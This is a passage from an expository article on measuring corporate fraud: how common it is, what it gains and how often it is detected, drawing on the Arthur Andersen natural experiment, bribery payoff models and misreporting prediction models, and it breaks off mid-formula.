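# Returns to corporate fraud and the share that goes undetected

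## The three quantities: how common fraud is, what it gains and how often it is caught

Corporate fraud is deception for money by a company or people acting for it. False accounts are the best-known form, but companies also bribe officials, secretly fix prices with competitors and bill governments for work nobody did. Economists and accounting researchers have tried to measure how common fraud is and what it is worth, but this is difficult because a successful fraud leaves no public record.

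If some of a firm's competitors commit fraud and most of them get away with it, how much does an honest firm lose by refusing to do the same? (In AI safety, this question bears on the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that a well-behaved AI system can match whatever a ruthless one does to gain resources.) An answer requires three numbers: the prevalence of fraud, meaning the share of firms committing it in a given period, whether or not they are caught; the gain from committing it; and the likelihood of detection. None of these can be observed directly. Court and regulatory files cover only the cases that surfaced, so an estimate of prevalence depends on an estimate of detection, and the figures for gains come almost entirely from firms that were caught.

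### What counts as fraud

The largest studies borrow their definition of fraud from American securities law. Rule 10b-5 prohibits "any untrue statement of a material fact" in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, as well as leaving out a material fact when the omission makes other statements misleading. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) explain in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that fraud has three elements in legal practice: misrepresentation, materiality (the false statement has to matter to investors) and intent.

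The data do not show whether executives intended to deceive, because only a court can establish intent, and the cases that Dyck and colleagues count, mostly class actions in which investors sue together, settled before any verdict. Executives have a strong reason to settle, since the insurance that companies buy for their directors and officers does not cover people whom a court convicts. So the statement that some percentage of firms "commit fraud" means that this percentage did something that could support a claim worth settling for at least $3 million. A few of those firms may have been careless or unlucky. Firms whose lies no lawyer noticed are missing from the observed count.

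Counting omissions as fraud usefully widens the definition. When prosecutors indicted the auction house Sotheby's for fixing prices with its rival Christie's, shareholders sued because the company had not disclosed how much of its revenue depended on the arrangement, although its accounts contained no accounting violation. In the earlier dataset that Dyck and colleagues describe, 35% of the securities violations were similar omissions about an underlying breach of the law. The US Supreme Court has since narrowed the scope for such claims. According to Justia's summary of *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the part of the securities rule about untrue statements and omissions covers half-truths but not pure silence. Some of the older lawsuits might therefore fail today if investors brought them in the same form.

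Bribery and price fixing belong in the same inquiry partly because companies have to hide them, which often means misleading investors as well. The other reason is that researchers know far more about the gains from these offences than about the gains from false accounts. A bribe usually buys a particular contract, so its benefit is easier to value. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017), in *Foreign Bribery*, took both the size of the bribe and the value of the benefit from enforcement documents and company filings. Researchers have also done a fair amount of work on how far discovered cartels (groups of firms that secretly agree on prices) raised their prices. However, Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration…*, note that very little is known about how many cartels there are.

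### From the observed cases to all of them

Prevalence and detection fit together in a simple identity:

Observed fraud = prevalence × detection likelihood

The detection likelihood is the chance that a fraud ever comes to light. Dividing the observed rate of fraud by this likelihood gives the prevalence. Dyck and colleagues studied large American public companies, those with more than $750 million in assets, from 1998 to 2005. In an average year, 3.39% of them were engaged in a securities fraud that later surfaced. Evidence from the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen suggests that about one fraud in three (0.332) surfaces. Dividing 3.39% by 0.332 gives 10.2%, so roughly one large company in ten was committing securities fraud in a given year.

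The estimated share of large companies committing fraud depends heavily on the detection likelihood. The 95% confidence interval for that likelihood runs from 0.24 to 0.45, which gives a share from about 14% down to 7.5%. If only one fraud in ten surfaced, the same 3.39% would imply that about a third of large companies were cheating. The 3.39% and the detection likelihood also have to cover the same offence, because auditors who are good at spotting invented revenue may have no way of noticing a price-fixing deal.

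### Exposure, punishment and time

The sanction probability, the chance that a regulator or court formally punishes a firm that commits fraud, is lower than the detection likelihood, because a fraud can come to light without any regulator punishing it. Dyck and colleagues report that between 2001 and 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued an average of 54 Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases a year, its public notices of accounting cases, while investors filed about 220 securities class actions a year. The Commission does not have the budget to pursue everything, and it failed to act on the financier Bernard Madoff despite six substantive complaints. In price fixing the gap is partly deliberate, because competition authorities run leniency programmes that let a firm off its fine if it confesses. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and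 Martín, 2019) reviews work that separates the two probabilities for this reason.

The other common mix-up concerns time. Many studies report an annual detection rate, the chance that a fraud still running comes to light within the year. Call it h. The fraud gets through one year undiscovered with probability 1 − h and through T years with probability (1 − h)^T, provided the rate stays constant. The chance that it comes to light at some point within T years is then

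1 − (1 − h)^T

If the annual chance of detection, h, is 15%, the chance of being caught is 56% within five years and 80% within ten. Two studies can therefore report different figures for the same risk. An annual rate of 13% is equivalent to a total chance of about one in three if the offence lasts three years.

Even specialists can confuse the overall chance of being caught with the annual chance. The paper by Karpoff and colleagues gives 6.4% as the probability that a bribe-paying firm faces enforcement action, but their own summary of the paper describes the same 6.4% as the chance of getting caught "in any given year". An annual chance of 6.4% would compound to 28% over a five-year bribery programme, more than four times the figure in the paper.

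The problem is worse for cartels, because data on how long discovered cartels lasted cannot show what share of all cartels is ever detected. A cartel can end because the authorities find it or because its members fall out, and the data give only the combined chance of ending. Suppose that chance is 15% a year. In the simplest version of Harrington and Wei's model, the share of cartels that the authorities ever find is the annual chance of discovery divided by 15%. They therefore find every cartel if the annual chance of discovery is 15%, one in three if it is 5%, and one in fifteen if it is 1%. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that the chance of federal authorities indicting a price-fixing conspiracy was at most 13% to 17% in a given year. Harrington and Wei quote a later author who took this to mean that only 13–17% of American cartels are ever detected, and a court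 brief by economists that cited such estimates as evidence that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected. Neither conclusion follows from the estimates, and Harrington acknowledges having misread the figure himself in earlier work.

One weakness of the compounding formula is that it treats every fraud as equally easy to find. If half of all frauds had a 30% chance of surfacing each year and the other half had none, the average would be 15%, and the formula would predict that 68% had surfaced after seven years. The true figure would be 46%, because the easily found frauds surface early, leaving mostly ones that never will.

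### What a dishonest act is worth

Karpoff and colleagues express the value of a contract won with a bribe as

Ex ante NPV = X − B − pC

X is the value of the contract, B the bribe, p the chance of getting caught and C the total penalty. "Ex ante net present value" means the expected worth of the act before the firm knows whether it will be caught. The total penalty has three parts. Direct costs include fines, settlements and the expense of an internal investigation. The restatement correction is the fall in the share price when investors learn that earlier accounts were wrong. The reputational loss is the further fall in value because customers, suppliers and lenders offer worse terms afterwards. The same formula works for other offences if the variables are redefined. For a cartel, X is the extra profit from the higher price.

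For a firm that gets caught, the chance p drops out and the ex post value is X − B − C. For example, if a contract is worth $100 million, the bribe costs $20 million, the penalty is $200 million and the chance of getting caught is 10%, the ex ante value of the deal is 100 − 20 − 20, or $60 million. A firm that gets caught loses $120 million. That loss doesn't show that the bribe was a bad bet, because bribery is profitable ex ante as long as the chance of getting caught is below (X − B)/C, which is 40% here. *What determines the return to bribery?*, by Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis, found a similar pattern in real cases from around the world. For the median firm, a bribe was worth close to zero given that the firm got caught, but each extra dollar of bribe was associated with an extra $6 to $9 of firm value ex ante.

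Using a single p is a simplification, because fraud is exposed more often than it is punished. Exposure causes market losses even if no authority imposes a fine. A more careful version would multiply the reputational loss and the restatement correction by the probability of detection, and the fines by the probability of a sanction. The distinction matters most for offences where one kind of penalty is much larger than the other.

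The $60 million is also more than an honest firm gives up, because it is the value of a contract already won, and an honest bidder sometimes wins too. The model of Karpoff and colleagues allows for this by giving a firm that bribes a higher probability of winning than one that does not. Suppose an honest bidder has a 40% chance when no one bribes, so its bid is worth $40 million. If its rivals start bribing, its chance drops to 10% and its bid is worth $10 million. If it bribed too, its chance might recover to 60%, making its bid worth $20 million after the bribe and the expected penalty (60 − 20 − 20). The firm therefore loses $30 million because its rivals cheat, but gives up only $10 million by staying honest. That $10 million is the forgone return, and the prevalence of fraud affects it only through an honest firm's odds of winning.

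The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, proposed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. With Y as the income from the offence and f as the punishment in money terms, expected utility is

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

For a risk-neutral offender this reduces to Y − pf, the bribery formula with X − B as the income. Becker defined p as convictions divided by all offences, so it is the probability of being sanctioned. The formula also assumes that offenders keep the proceeds after conviction. A variant in a law-and-economics text on FindLaw counts the gain only for offenders who escape, which would cut the ex ante value in the bribery example from $60 million to $52 million.

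Becker held that some people become criminals "because their benefits and costs differ", not because their basic motives do. His model still includes willingness to break the law as one influence on how many offences a person commits, and Karpoff and colleagues likewise include a manager's code of ethics in C. Measuring the return an honest firm forgoes means leaving that ethical cost out, because the aim is to find how much money the firm turns down on account of a cost its competitors don't count.

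Competition authorities apply the same logic to yearly figures. García-Verdugo and colleagues cite a result that a fine deters a cartel if it is at least the yearly illicit profit divided by the annual detection rate. At a 20% detection rate, the fine has to be at least five times the yearly profit.

### Who gains and who pays

The discussion so far has treated the firm as one person, but the manager who decides on a fraud often isn't the one who pays for it. Suppose a chief executive owns 1% of the shares and collects a $5 million bonus on false results that later cost the company $100 million. The executive's share of the loss is $1 million. Dyck and colleagues start from the problem that managers with small stakes may break the law even when the company loses by it. Bribery seems to be different, since Karpoff and colleagues find that the projects involved had a strongly positive expected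 value for the company. They conclude that firms bribe in pursuit of profit, which the current owners share.

Later investors are in a worse position, because they may buy shares at a price inflated by the fraud. Dyck and colleagues' cost estimate covers only shareholders of the firms that commit fraud. It excludes outsiders such as lenders, employees with pensions at stake, customers, tax authorities and honest competitors.

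Much of the money that these groups gain and lose is transferred between them, with no loss to society as a whole. Suppose a share is really worth $80 and false accounts push it to $100. An owner who sells at $100 gains $20, and the buyer loses $20 when the truth comes out. If the price then falls past $80 to $60, the second $20 consists of fines, legal costs and lost business. The government collects the fines, and some of the lost business goes to competitors. Society loses the resources spent on committing and concealing fraud, along with useful activity that stops because trust has gone. The Japanese company Olympus hid a $730 million loss for 20 years, partly through bad acquisitions that cost it $300 million, though some of that money presumably went to whoever sold the businesses.

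The best-known figure in the field is the estimate by Dyck and colleagues that fraud "destroys" 1.6% of the value of American public companies each year, or $830 billion in 2021. They multiply a prevalence of 10% by an average loss per fraud of 15.6% of market capitalization (the total value of a company's shares). This is a loss to shareholders, and we can infer little from it about how much anyone else gained or lost. Becker suggested that transfers and real costs might be similar anyway, because if anyone can become a thief, thieves will put in time, capital and risk worth about as much as they take. The argument is weaker for corporate fraud, since only people already running a company can falsify its accounts.

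When a fraud mostly damages the company that commits it, the owners of an honest competitor lose nothing by refusing to do the same, and may gain some customers. Refusing costs them money only when the fraud would bring money into the firm from somebody else, such as overcharged customers or a public budget.

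## Arthur Andersen's collapse: the estimate that one fraud in three is caught

The estimate that one fraud in three is caught, which turns an observed fraud rate of 3.39% among large companies into an estimated 10%, comes from the collapse of Arthur Andersen. Andersen was one of the "Big Five" accounting firms, which audited most big American companies, and its clients included the energy company Enron. In October 2001 Enron acknowledged that the Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into possible conflicts of interest at the company, and the scandal over its false accounts followed within weeks. Prosecutors indicted Andersen for obstruction of justice in March 2002, a jury convicted it in June, and every Andersen client had to find another auditor.

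Nobody can count hidden frauds directly, but Andersen's collapse provides a partial way around this. For about two years, auditors, journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) looked much harder at Andersen's former clients than at other companies. They did so because of Enron, regardless of what the other clients had done. If more old frauds surfaced among those clients than elsewhere, the difference gives an idea of how many usually stay hidden.

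### Why the former clients came under scrutiny

The new auditors had the strongest reason to look for problems. In an August 2014 working paper, an early version of the study, Dyck and colleagues explain that an auditor who takes over a client wants to reveal the predecessor's mistakes before becoming responsible for them. The new auditors also had unusual bargaining power, because a large competitor had collapsed and its clients all needed a replacement at about the same time. Research cited in the published paper found that successors charged higher fees to companies that had been with Andersen longer, presumably because they expected more trouble there.

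Investors seem to have been suspicious too, since the share prices of Andersen's clients fell when its problems became public. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, re-examined the best-known result of this kind and asked whether it reflected Andersen's lost reputation or other influences on the same shares. The share prices are only supporting evidence, and Dyck and colleagues do not use them to calculate the detection likelihood.

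### The comparison and its two assumptions

The study covered 353 large companies that Andersen audited in 2001 and 2,404 that it did not. Dyck and colleagues set the start of the extra scrutiny at 30 November 2001, a week after the *New York Times* ran a story on the damage to Andersen's reputation. They counted the frauds that began before that date and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Moving the date a month in either direction made little difference. Because these frauds were already under way, the extra scrutiny cannot have deterred anyone from starting them.

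For each group, the share of companies with an exposed fraud is the prevalence of fraud multiplied by the detection likelihood:

Exposed rate (Andersen clients) = prevalence (Andersen clients) × detection likelihood (Andersen clients)

Exposed rate (other firms) = prevalence (other firms) × detection likelihood (other firms)

Researchers can observe only the two exposed rates. To get from these to the detection likelihood, Dyck and colleagues make two assumptions. The equal-fraud assumption is that fraud was as common among Andersen's clients as among other firms before the collapse. The full-exposure assumption is that every fraud at a former Andersen client came to light, so that the detection likelihood for that group is 1. Dividing the second equation by the first makes the prevalence cancel, and what remains is

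Detection likelihood (other firms) = exposed rate (other firms) ÷ exposed rate (Andersen clients)

For example, 14.4% of the former Andersen clients had to restate accounts because of an old misstatement, compared with 4.9% of the other firms. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so on these assumptions about a third of such misstatements normally come to light.

It is easy to see what happens if the assumptions are wrong. Call the ratio of the two exposed rates R. Let e be the share of frauds at former Andersen clients that really did surface, and let k be the prevalence of fraud at Andersen's clients relative to other firms. Then

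Detection likelihood (other firms) = R × e × k

Dyck and colleagues assume that every fraud at former Andersen clients surfaced (e = 1) and that these clients were as fraudulent as other firms (k = 1). If only half of those frauds surfaced (e = 0.5), the true detection likelihood would be half the published one, and there would be twice as much fraud as they estimate. If Andersen's clients had been three times as fraudulent as other firms (k = 3), an R of one third would be consistent with no hidden fraud. Most of the argument over the estimate is about how far e and k could be from 1.

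### Four measures and the counts behind them

Dyck and colleagues apply the method to four kinds of misconduct. Auditor-detected fraud is securities fraud that came out because an auditor resigned or refused to give the accounts a clean opinion. Restatements are formal corrections of published accounts, excluding those that fixed clerical errors. The other two are securities class actions in general and the SEC's enforcement releases (AAERs).

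The paper gives the total number of cases and the ratio for each measure, which together determine the number of cases in each group.

| Measure | Former Andersen clients (of 353) | Other firms (of 2,404) | Detection likelihood | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor-detected fraud | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 | 0.12 to 0.73 |
| Restatements | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.47 |
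| Securities class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 | 0.26 to 0.84 |
| AAERs | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.96 |
| Auditor-detected fraud and restatements pooled | 58 | 131 | 0.33 | 0.24 to 0.45 |

The interval in the last row is the published one. The intervals for the separate measures come from the standard formula for the ratio of two counts, which gives the published interval when applied to the pooled counts.

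All four measures point the same way, which is good evidence that some misconduct normally stays hidden, but the share is far less certain. If auditors had exposed fraud at former Andersen clients only as often as elsewhere, there would have been two cases among the 353. There were seven, so the estimate of 0.29 depends on about five extra companies. With six cases it would be 0.34, and with eight it would be 0.26.

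Those few companies were also concentrated in one sector, communications and transport, where Andersen had an unusually large share of the business. When Dyck and colleagues leave out that sector, the estimate for auditor-detected fraud rises from 0.29 to 0.59 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from 1, because the exclusion removes four of the seven Andersen cases but only one of the other fourteen. Dyck and colleagues describe their results as substantially unchanged when they remove industries, which is fair for restatements (0.31 to 0.37 whichever industry they drop) but hard to accept for auditor-detected fraud.

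The pooled figure therefore gets its precision from restatements, which make up 168 of the 189 cases behind it. So "one fraud in three is caught" is mostly a finding about restatements, and a restatement need not involve fraud. Dyck and colleagues made this point in 2014, when they preferred class actions to restatements because restatements "include many non-material cases". They cited a study that had classified 73.6% of the restatements in a government database as unintentional. The published paper removes clerical errors, but honest misreadings of complicated rules presumably remain.

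Full exposure is least plausible for class actions in general, since many of them concern offences outside the accounts. AAERs depend on the Commission deciding to bring a case, and Dyck and colleagues argue that it had little to gain from cases connected with an auditor that no longer existed. They conclude that the estimates from these two measures, 0.47 and 0.52, are too high. There is still a reasonable case for pooling them with the other two, which would give 0.38, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.49.

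A smaller problem is that some companies may appear in the pooled sample twice, because an auditor who exposes a fraud often forces a restatement as well, while the published interval treats all 189 cases as independent. Correcting this would change little, since the interval from restatements alone is nearly the same.

### Whether Andersen's clients were worse to begin with

Enron makes the assumption that Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other firms look doubtful, and Dyck and colleagues spend much of the paper defending it. They note that Andersen was convicted of obstructing justice, not of bad auditing, and that the US Supreme Court later overturned the conviction unanimously. Two earlier studies had found that Andersen's clients restated their accounts no more often than comparable firms and performed no differently.

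Their own comparison covers 1998 to 2000, before the scandal, with 483 Andersen clients and 1,792 other large firms. Of Andersen's clients, 7.0% had a securities class action that qualified as fraud, against 8.5% of the others. The figures were 3.5% and 4.6% for AAERs, and 1.9% and 2.0% for auditor-detected fraud. Restatements were somewhat more common among Andersen's clients (16.4% against 13.7%), but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

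These comparisons count only misconduct that came to light, and a larger sample of firms would not fix that. Suppose Andersen was lax, so that its clients committed 50% more fraud than other firms but each fraud was a third less likely to surface. The observed rates would then be identical, but k would be 1.5, and the detection likelihood for other firms would be 0.50 instead of 0.33.

Dyck and colleagues also compare Andersen's clients with other firms on two scores that accounting researchers use to flag likely manipulation. The scores are calculated from a company's published figures, so they don't depend on anyone having caught the company. Andersen's clients look slightly cleaner on both. This is useful evidence against the idea that Andersen was a lax auditor, but the scores are crude. One put 59% of Andersen's clients and 62% of other firms above its threshold for suspicion, and an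 indicator that flags about three in five large companies might well miss a moderate difference between the two groups.

Houston, where Enron had its headquarters, is the one place with direct evidence that Andersen was worse than its competitors. Researchers had found that clients of its Houston office managed their earnings (adjusted the figures to look better) more than clients of the other Big Five offices in the city. Dyck and colleagues matched each Andersen client in Texas with a similar client of another Big Five firm in the same industry and found no significant difference in any of their measures. They also recalculated the detection likelihood without Texas, which removes 33 Andersen clients. The results were 0.25 for auditor-detected fraud, 0.32 for restatements, 0.44 for class actions and 0.55 for AAERs. These are all close to the original estimates, so Houston does not explain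 them.

They also ran a placebo test, repeating the comparison for misconduct that came to light from 2004 to 2006, when the special attention to Andersen's former clients had presumably faded. If those companies were in businesses where fraud was more common or easier to find, they should still have stood out. The ratio was 1.12 for restatements and 0.98 for AAERs, so former Andersen clients were caught about as often as other companies. For class actions it was 0.63, but with only about 10 cases among the former clients and 43 among the others, that figure is statistically indistinguishable from both 1 and the original 0.47.

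The placebo test is good evidence that Andersen's clients were not unusually dishonest companies. It is much weaker evidence that Andersen was not an unusually tolerant auditor, because by 2004 its former clients all had new auditors, and any fraud that a tolerant auditor had encouraged would have been less likely to continue.

The experiment measures how many frauds surfaced within about two years, and those that stayed hidden might have surfaced later without any special scrutiny. In that case, former Andersen clients should have had fewer restatements from 2004 to 2006, because theirs had come early. In 2002 and 2003 they had about 34 more restatements than the other firms' rate would predict. From 2004 to 2006 they had about 52, seven fewer than predicted. Some of the extra restatements may therefore have been early, but probably not most of them.

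### Too little exposure and too much

The full-exposure assumption is almost certainly false, as Dyck and colleagues acknowledge. They present one in three as an upper limit on detection, which makes their estimate of the amount of fraud a lower limit. A study they cite estimates that 25% of Andersen's clients followed their audit partner to another firm. These partners had little reason to reveal that the previous year's accounts were wrong. However, the chief executive of Grant Thornton, which took on some of these clients, testified that other people there had reviewed the work, so the change of firm probably had some effect even in these cases.

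As a rough calculation, suppose the scrutiny had no effect in that quarter of companies, so that frauds there surfaced only at the normal rate, and exposed every fraud in the other three quarters. The detection likelihood would then fall from 0.33 to 0.27, and the estimated prevalence of securities fraud would rise from 10.2% to about 12.5%. That is a sizeable increase, but 12.5% is still inside the published interval.

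Scrutiny of other companies also increased after Enron and then WorldCom, a telecommunications company whose accounting fraud became public in 2002. Any frauds this exposed at the 2,404 other firms narrow the gap between the two groups and make normal detection look better than it is. The comparison also leaves out companies that did not survive for at least a year after Andersen's collapse. Some of the worst frauds may have been at those companies, but it is unclear how leaving them out affects the ratio.

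The method can also overstate how much misconduct stays hidden. In their 2014 paper Dyck and colleagues expected new auditors to "clean house", correcting everything from gross errors to overly aggressive reporting, and they cited research showing that the former clients' accounts became more conservative. But auditors made nervous by a competitor's collapse will also demand corrections where another competent auditor would have accepted the original figure. Each such correction raises the exposed rate among former Andersen clients and so lowers the estimated detection likelihood. If 10 of the 51 restatements were of this kind, the detection likelihood from restatements would be 0.42 instead of 0.34. If 17 were, it would be 0.51.

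The published paper describes its estimate as a lower limit on fraud, which is too strong. The estimate would be a lower limit if every restatement corrected a real violation, but the paper discusses at length the fraud that may have stayed hidden and hardly mentions that overly cautious auditors may have required unnecessary restatements. It seems right to count an aggressive figure that a strict auditor would reject as a violation, and to conclude from the experiment that most of these go uncorrected. But the result is then about aggressive accounting, and is weaker evidence about deception.

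Class actions are less affected by this problem, since a nervous auditor cannot create a lawsuit that a company will pay millions to settle. They are more affected by any frauds the scrutiny missed. The estimate from class actions is 0.47, but it would be 0.33 if the scrutiny had exposed 70% of the relevant frauds at former Andersen clients, which is quite possible. The evidence as a whole fits a detection likelihood between about a quarter and a half, and one third is a sensible middle value.

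### How many companies that implies

The 10% estimate for securities fraud comes from dividing the observed rate for class actions by the detection likelihood for accounting misconduct. Using the detection likelihood for class actions, 0.47, would give 7.2%. Dyck and colleagues prefer the accounting figure, which is lower, because they think non-accounting fraud is at least as hard to find as accounting fraud.

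The 2014 version states this step as an assumption and justifies it on the grounds that companies have to publish accounts, which outsiders can compare with past years and with competitors. It also tests the opposite extreme, in which every fraud outside the accounts is detected. About 65% of the frauds in that dataset involved the accounts. Applying the same extreme case to the 2023 figures gives an overall detection likelihood of 0.57 and a prevalence of 6.0%. It is implausible that every such fraud is detected, so 6% is close to the lowest prevalence the data can support if both main assumptions hold.

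The published interval of 7% to 14% covers only chance variation in the pooled counts. It does not account for the choice of detection likelihood or the possibility that the equal-fraud and full-exposure assumptions are wrong.

Dyck and colleagues make the same calculation for their other measures. It gives 8% for the kind of misconduct that leads to an AAER and 2.5% for severe misreporting of the kind auditors expose. Accounting violations are far more common, at 41% of large companies in an average year, with an interval from 30% to 55%. Dyck and colleagues caution against concluding that 41% of large companies seriously misreport, because they had no good way to remove inconsequential cases. The 41% is best read as the share of companies whose accounts contain a violation, beyond a clerical slip, that would require a correction if anyone noticed it.

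Fraud rates varied widely around their averages for the period. By the same method, securities fraud rose from 8.7% of large companies in 1998–1999 to 14.6% in 2000–2001, at the end of the stock-market boom, and then fell to 7.0% by 2004–2005. Earlier research had also found that companies start more frauds in good times, when investors watch less closely and managers gain more from cheating. Accounting violations, by contrast, rose from 22% in 1998–1999 to 55% in 2002–2003 and stayed there.

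The second trend may be partly an artefact, because Dyck and colleagues divide the observed rate in every year by the same 0.33, although auditors and regulators were almost certainly catching more after Enron than before. If the chance of detecting a misstatement rose from a third to a half, a restatement rate of 18% would mean that 37% of companies were misreporting, instead of 55%. The same correction would lower the later figures for securities fraud.

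### Smaller companies

Most public companies have less than $750 million in assets, and Dyck and colleagues repeated the experiment on 7,553 of them, including 772 former Andersen clients. The detection likelihood for restatements was 0.42, a little higher than for large companies. For AAERs it was 0.64, but there were only 40 cases, so this result is compatible with no hidden misconduct. For class actions it was 0.29, much lower than the 0.47 for large companies.

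In the two years after the collapse, lawyers brought qualifying class actions against 2% of large companies that had never been Andersen clients and only 0.5% of small ones. They probably sue small companies less often because there is less money to recover, so a small firm that misleads investors is more likely to avoid a suit. The number of cases is small, with 13 suits against former Andersen clients and 33 against the others.

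The small-company sample also explains a puzzling result from an earlier study of companies audited by the remaining Big Four firms. The study compared how often auditors warned that a client might not survive. Among large companies, former Andersen clients received this warning more often than others (5.6% against 2.3%), which would imply a detection likelihood of 0.41. Among small companies, they received it less often (6.2% against 14.5%), the opposite of what the scrutiny explanation predicts. Dyck and colleagues suspected that the Big Four had accepted only the best of Andersen's small clients and left the doubtful ones to lesser firms. When they included small companies with any auditor, more misconduct was exposed among the former Andersen clients.

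### Earlier versions and the age of the data

The estimated prevalence of fraud has come down as the paper has been revised. In a 2013 version, Dyck and colleagues estimated a 14.5% chance that a large company was engaged in fraud in any given year. Their August 2014 estimate was 15%, based on an observed rate of 4.0% and a detection likelihood of 0.267. By 2021 they estimated a detection likelihood of one third and a prevalence of 11%. The prevalence estimate in the published paper is 10%.

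The 2014 estimate of the detection likelihood, 0.267, used only auditor-detected fraud, with about 6 cases among 277 former Andersen clients and 10 among 1,730 other firms. The 2014 observed fraud rate of 4.0% included an allowance for frauds that had not yet surfaced when the data ended. Dividing that rate by the later detection likelihood gives 12%, so about three points of the fall in the estimated fraud rate from 15% to 10% come from the change in the detection likelihood and the other two from the lower observed rate.

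The choice of measure mattered even more than the version. In 2014 Dyck and colleagues also calculated detection likelihoods of 0.45 for class actions that involved misstated accounts, 0.54 for all class actions and 0.57 for AAERs, which gave an estimated prevalence of between 7% and 9%. A second method in the same paper, which did not use Andersen, estimated how often frauds would surface if a company had many analysts and journalists following it, shares that were easy to sell short, an industry regulator, employees who could earn money by reporting fraud, and the stricter laws that followed Enron. The predicted rate of exposed fraud was 8.4% with all of these in place and 1.8% otherwise, which implies a detection likelihood of 0.22 and a prevalence of 18%.

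The authors acknowledge that managers who know many people are watching will commit less fraud, so the two groups compared in this method do not start out equal. This would make the true likelihood of detection even lower than estimated. On the other hand, a statistical model has to extrapolate to a company with every one of these features, and the published paper leaves the method out.

None of the versions is much evidence about fraud today, because the observed rates cover 1998 to 2005 and the detection likelihood comes from frauds that began before December 2001. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed in response to Enron and WorldCom, tightened the rules on audits and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts. Dyck and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it reduced fraud. Their best-known cost figure, $830 billion for 2021, nevertheless applies the old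 10% to that year's stock market.

The evidence also comes from the United States. Alexander Dyck speculates that the ratio of undetected to detected fraud is not very different in Canada, according to his own school, the Rotman School of Management, but the study contains no Canadian data. No auditor of Andersen's size has collapsed since, so researchers have not been able to repeat the experiment on a comparable group of large companies under the newer rules.

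## Prediction models: the estimate that regulators punish one misreporting firm in thirty

Unlike the Andersen experiment, which depended on an auditor's collapse, prediction models need only a list of companies that regulators have punished for misreporting. Researchers work out how those companies' accounts differed from everyone else's, then count how many unpunished companies had similar accounts. The best-known estimate from this method is that regulators eventually sanction about one misreporting firm in thirty, much lower than the one in three from the Andersen experiment.

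### From punished firms to unpunished ones

Data on punished firms usually come from the enforcement releases (AAERs) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Dechow et al. (2011), who developed a measure of misreporting risk known as the F-score, used these releases rather than lawsuits or restatements because shareholders tend to sue companies whose share price has fallen a long way, and a restatement may correct an honest mistake. They wrote "misstatement" instead of "fraud" because companies that the SEC accuses typically neither admit nor deny guilt.

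The researcher labels each company 1 for a given year if regulators later sanctioned it over that year's accounts, and 0 if they did not. The next step is to fit a formula that predicts the label from the published figures. In a logistic model, a common type, the formula is

Score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The x's are features of the accounts, such as sales growth, and the b's are weights chosen to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Daniel Beneish's M-Score, which dates from the late 1990s, combines eight ratios in a similar way. One rises when customers' unpaid bills grow faster than sales, which can be a sign of invented revenue. Vlahakis (2022), in *M-Score model remains most viable means of predicting corporate fraud*, reported research showing that the M-Score is still the most economical model for investors, though Beneish co-wrote the research.

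To count misreporting firms from a model's scores, a researcher must pick a cut-off and treat every company above it as a suspect. A lower cut-off flags more of the misreporting firms and more of the honest ones. The right balance depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance* argues that accounting researchers usually worry far more about false alarms than about misses. A cut-off that suits an investor avoiding bad shares may be useless for measuring prevalence. The one used in the Andersen study, for example, flagged three in five large companies.

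The usual measure of how well a model ranks firms is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which does not depend on the cut-off. The curve plots the share of sanctioned firms flagged against the share of unsanctioned firms flagged as the cut-off moves. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen sanctioned firm scores higher than a randomly chosen unsanctioned one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. In a study summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020), a logistic model with 14 financial ratios had an AUC of 0.672, and a machine-learning model with raw accounting figures reached 0.725. The study flagged the top 1% of firms because fewer than 1% a year typically appear in SEC releases. This suits an investigator with time for a few dozen firms, but it cannot show how common misreporting is, because the study chose the 1% in advance.

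*The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2020, revised 2023) uses a logistic model to estimate how many companies misreport. The model had an AUC of 0.78 on data not used to fit it, and three machine-learning models did equally well. It implies that in an average year, 22.3% of the listed companies in Compustat, a database of company accounts, are misreporting in a way that regulators could sanction. The average violation lasts 3.1 years, so 7.2% of companies start misreporting each year (22.3% divided by 3.1). Regulators eventually sanction 3.5% of those companies.

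Out of 10,000 listed companies, 2,230 are misreporting at any time, 720 start each year, and regulators eventually punish about 25 of those 720. Since each violation lasts 3.1 years, about 78 companies (0.78%) are at any time committing a violation that regulators will later punish. *The Prevalence and Costs of Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Koski and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same paper, described the 3.5% as firms that "eventually are caught and sanctioned". Readers who overlook "and sanctioned" could easily mistake the probability of being sanctioned for the probability of being detected.

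The number of sanctions is the most reliable part of the estimate. With 8,000 listed companies, for example, there would be about 20 new cases a year. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) counted 585 firms that the SEC targeted for misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002, or 23 a year. The average duration is less certain, because nobody can observe how long an undiscovered violation lasts. If the average were five years, only 4.5% of companies would start misreporting each year, and regulators would sanction 5.6% of them. But most of the uncertainty comes from the 22.3% figure.

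### How false alarms inflate the count

Call the true prevalence π, the share of misreporting firms that the model flags s, and the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of honest firms that it flags, a. Then

Flagged share = π × s + (1 − π) × a

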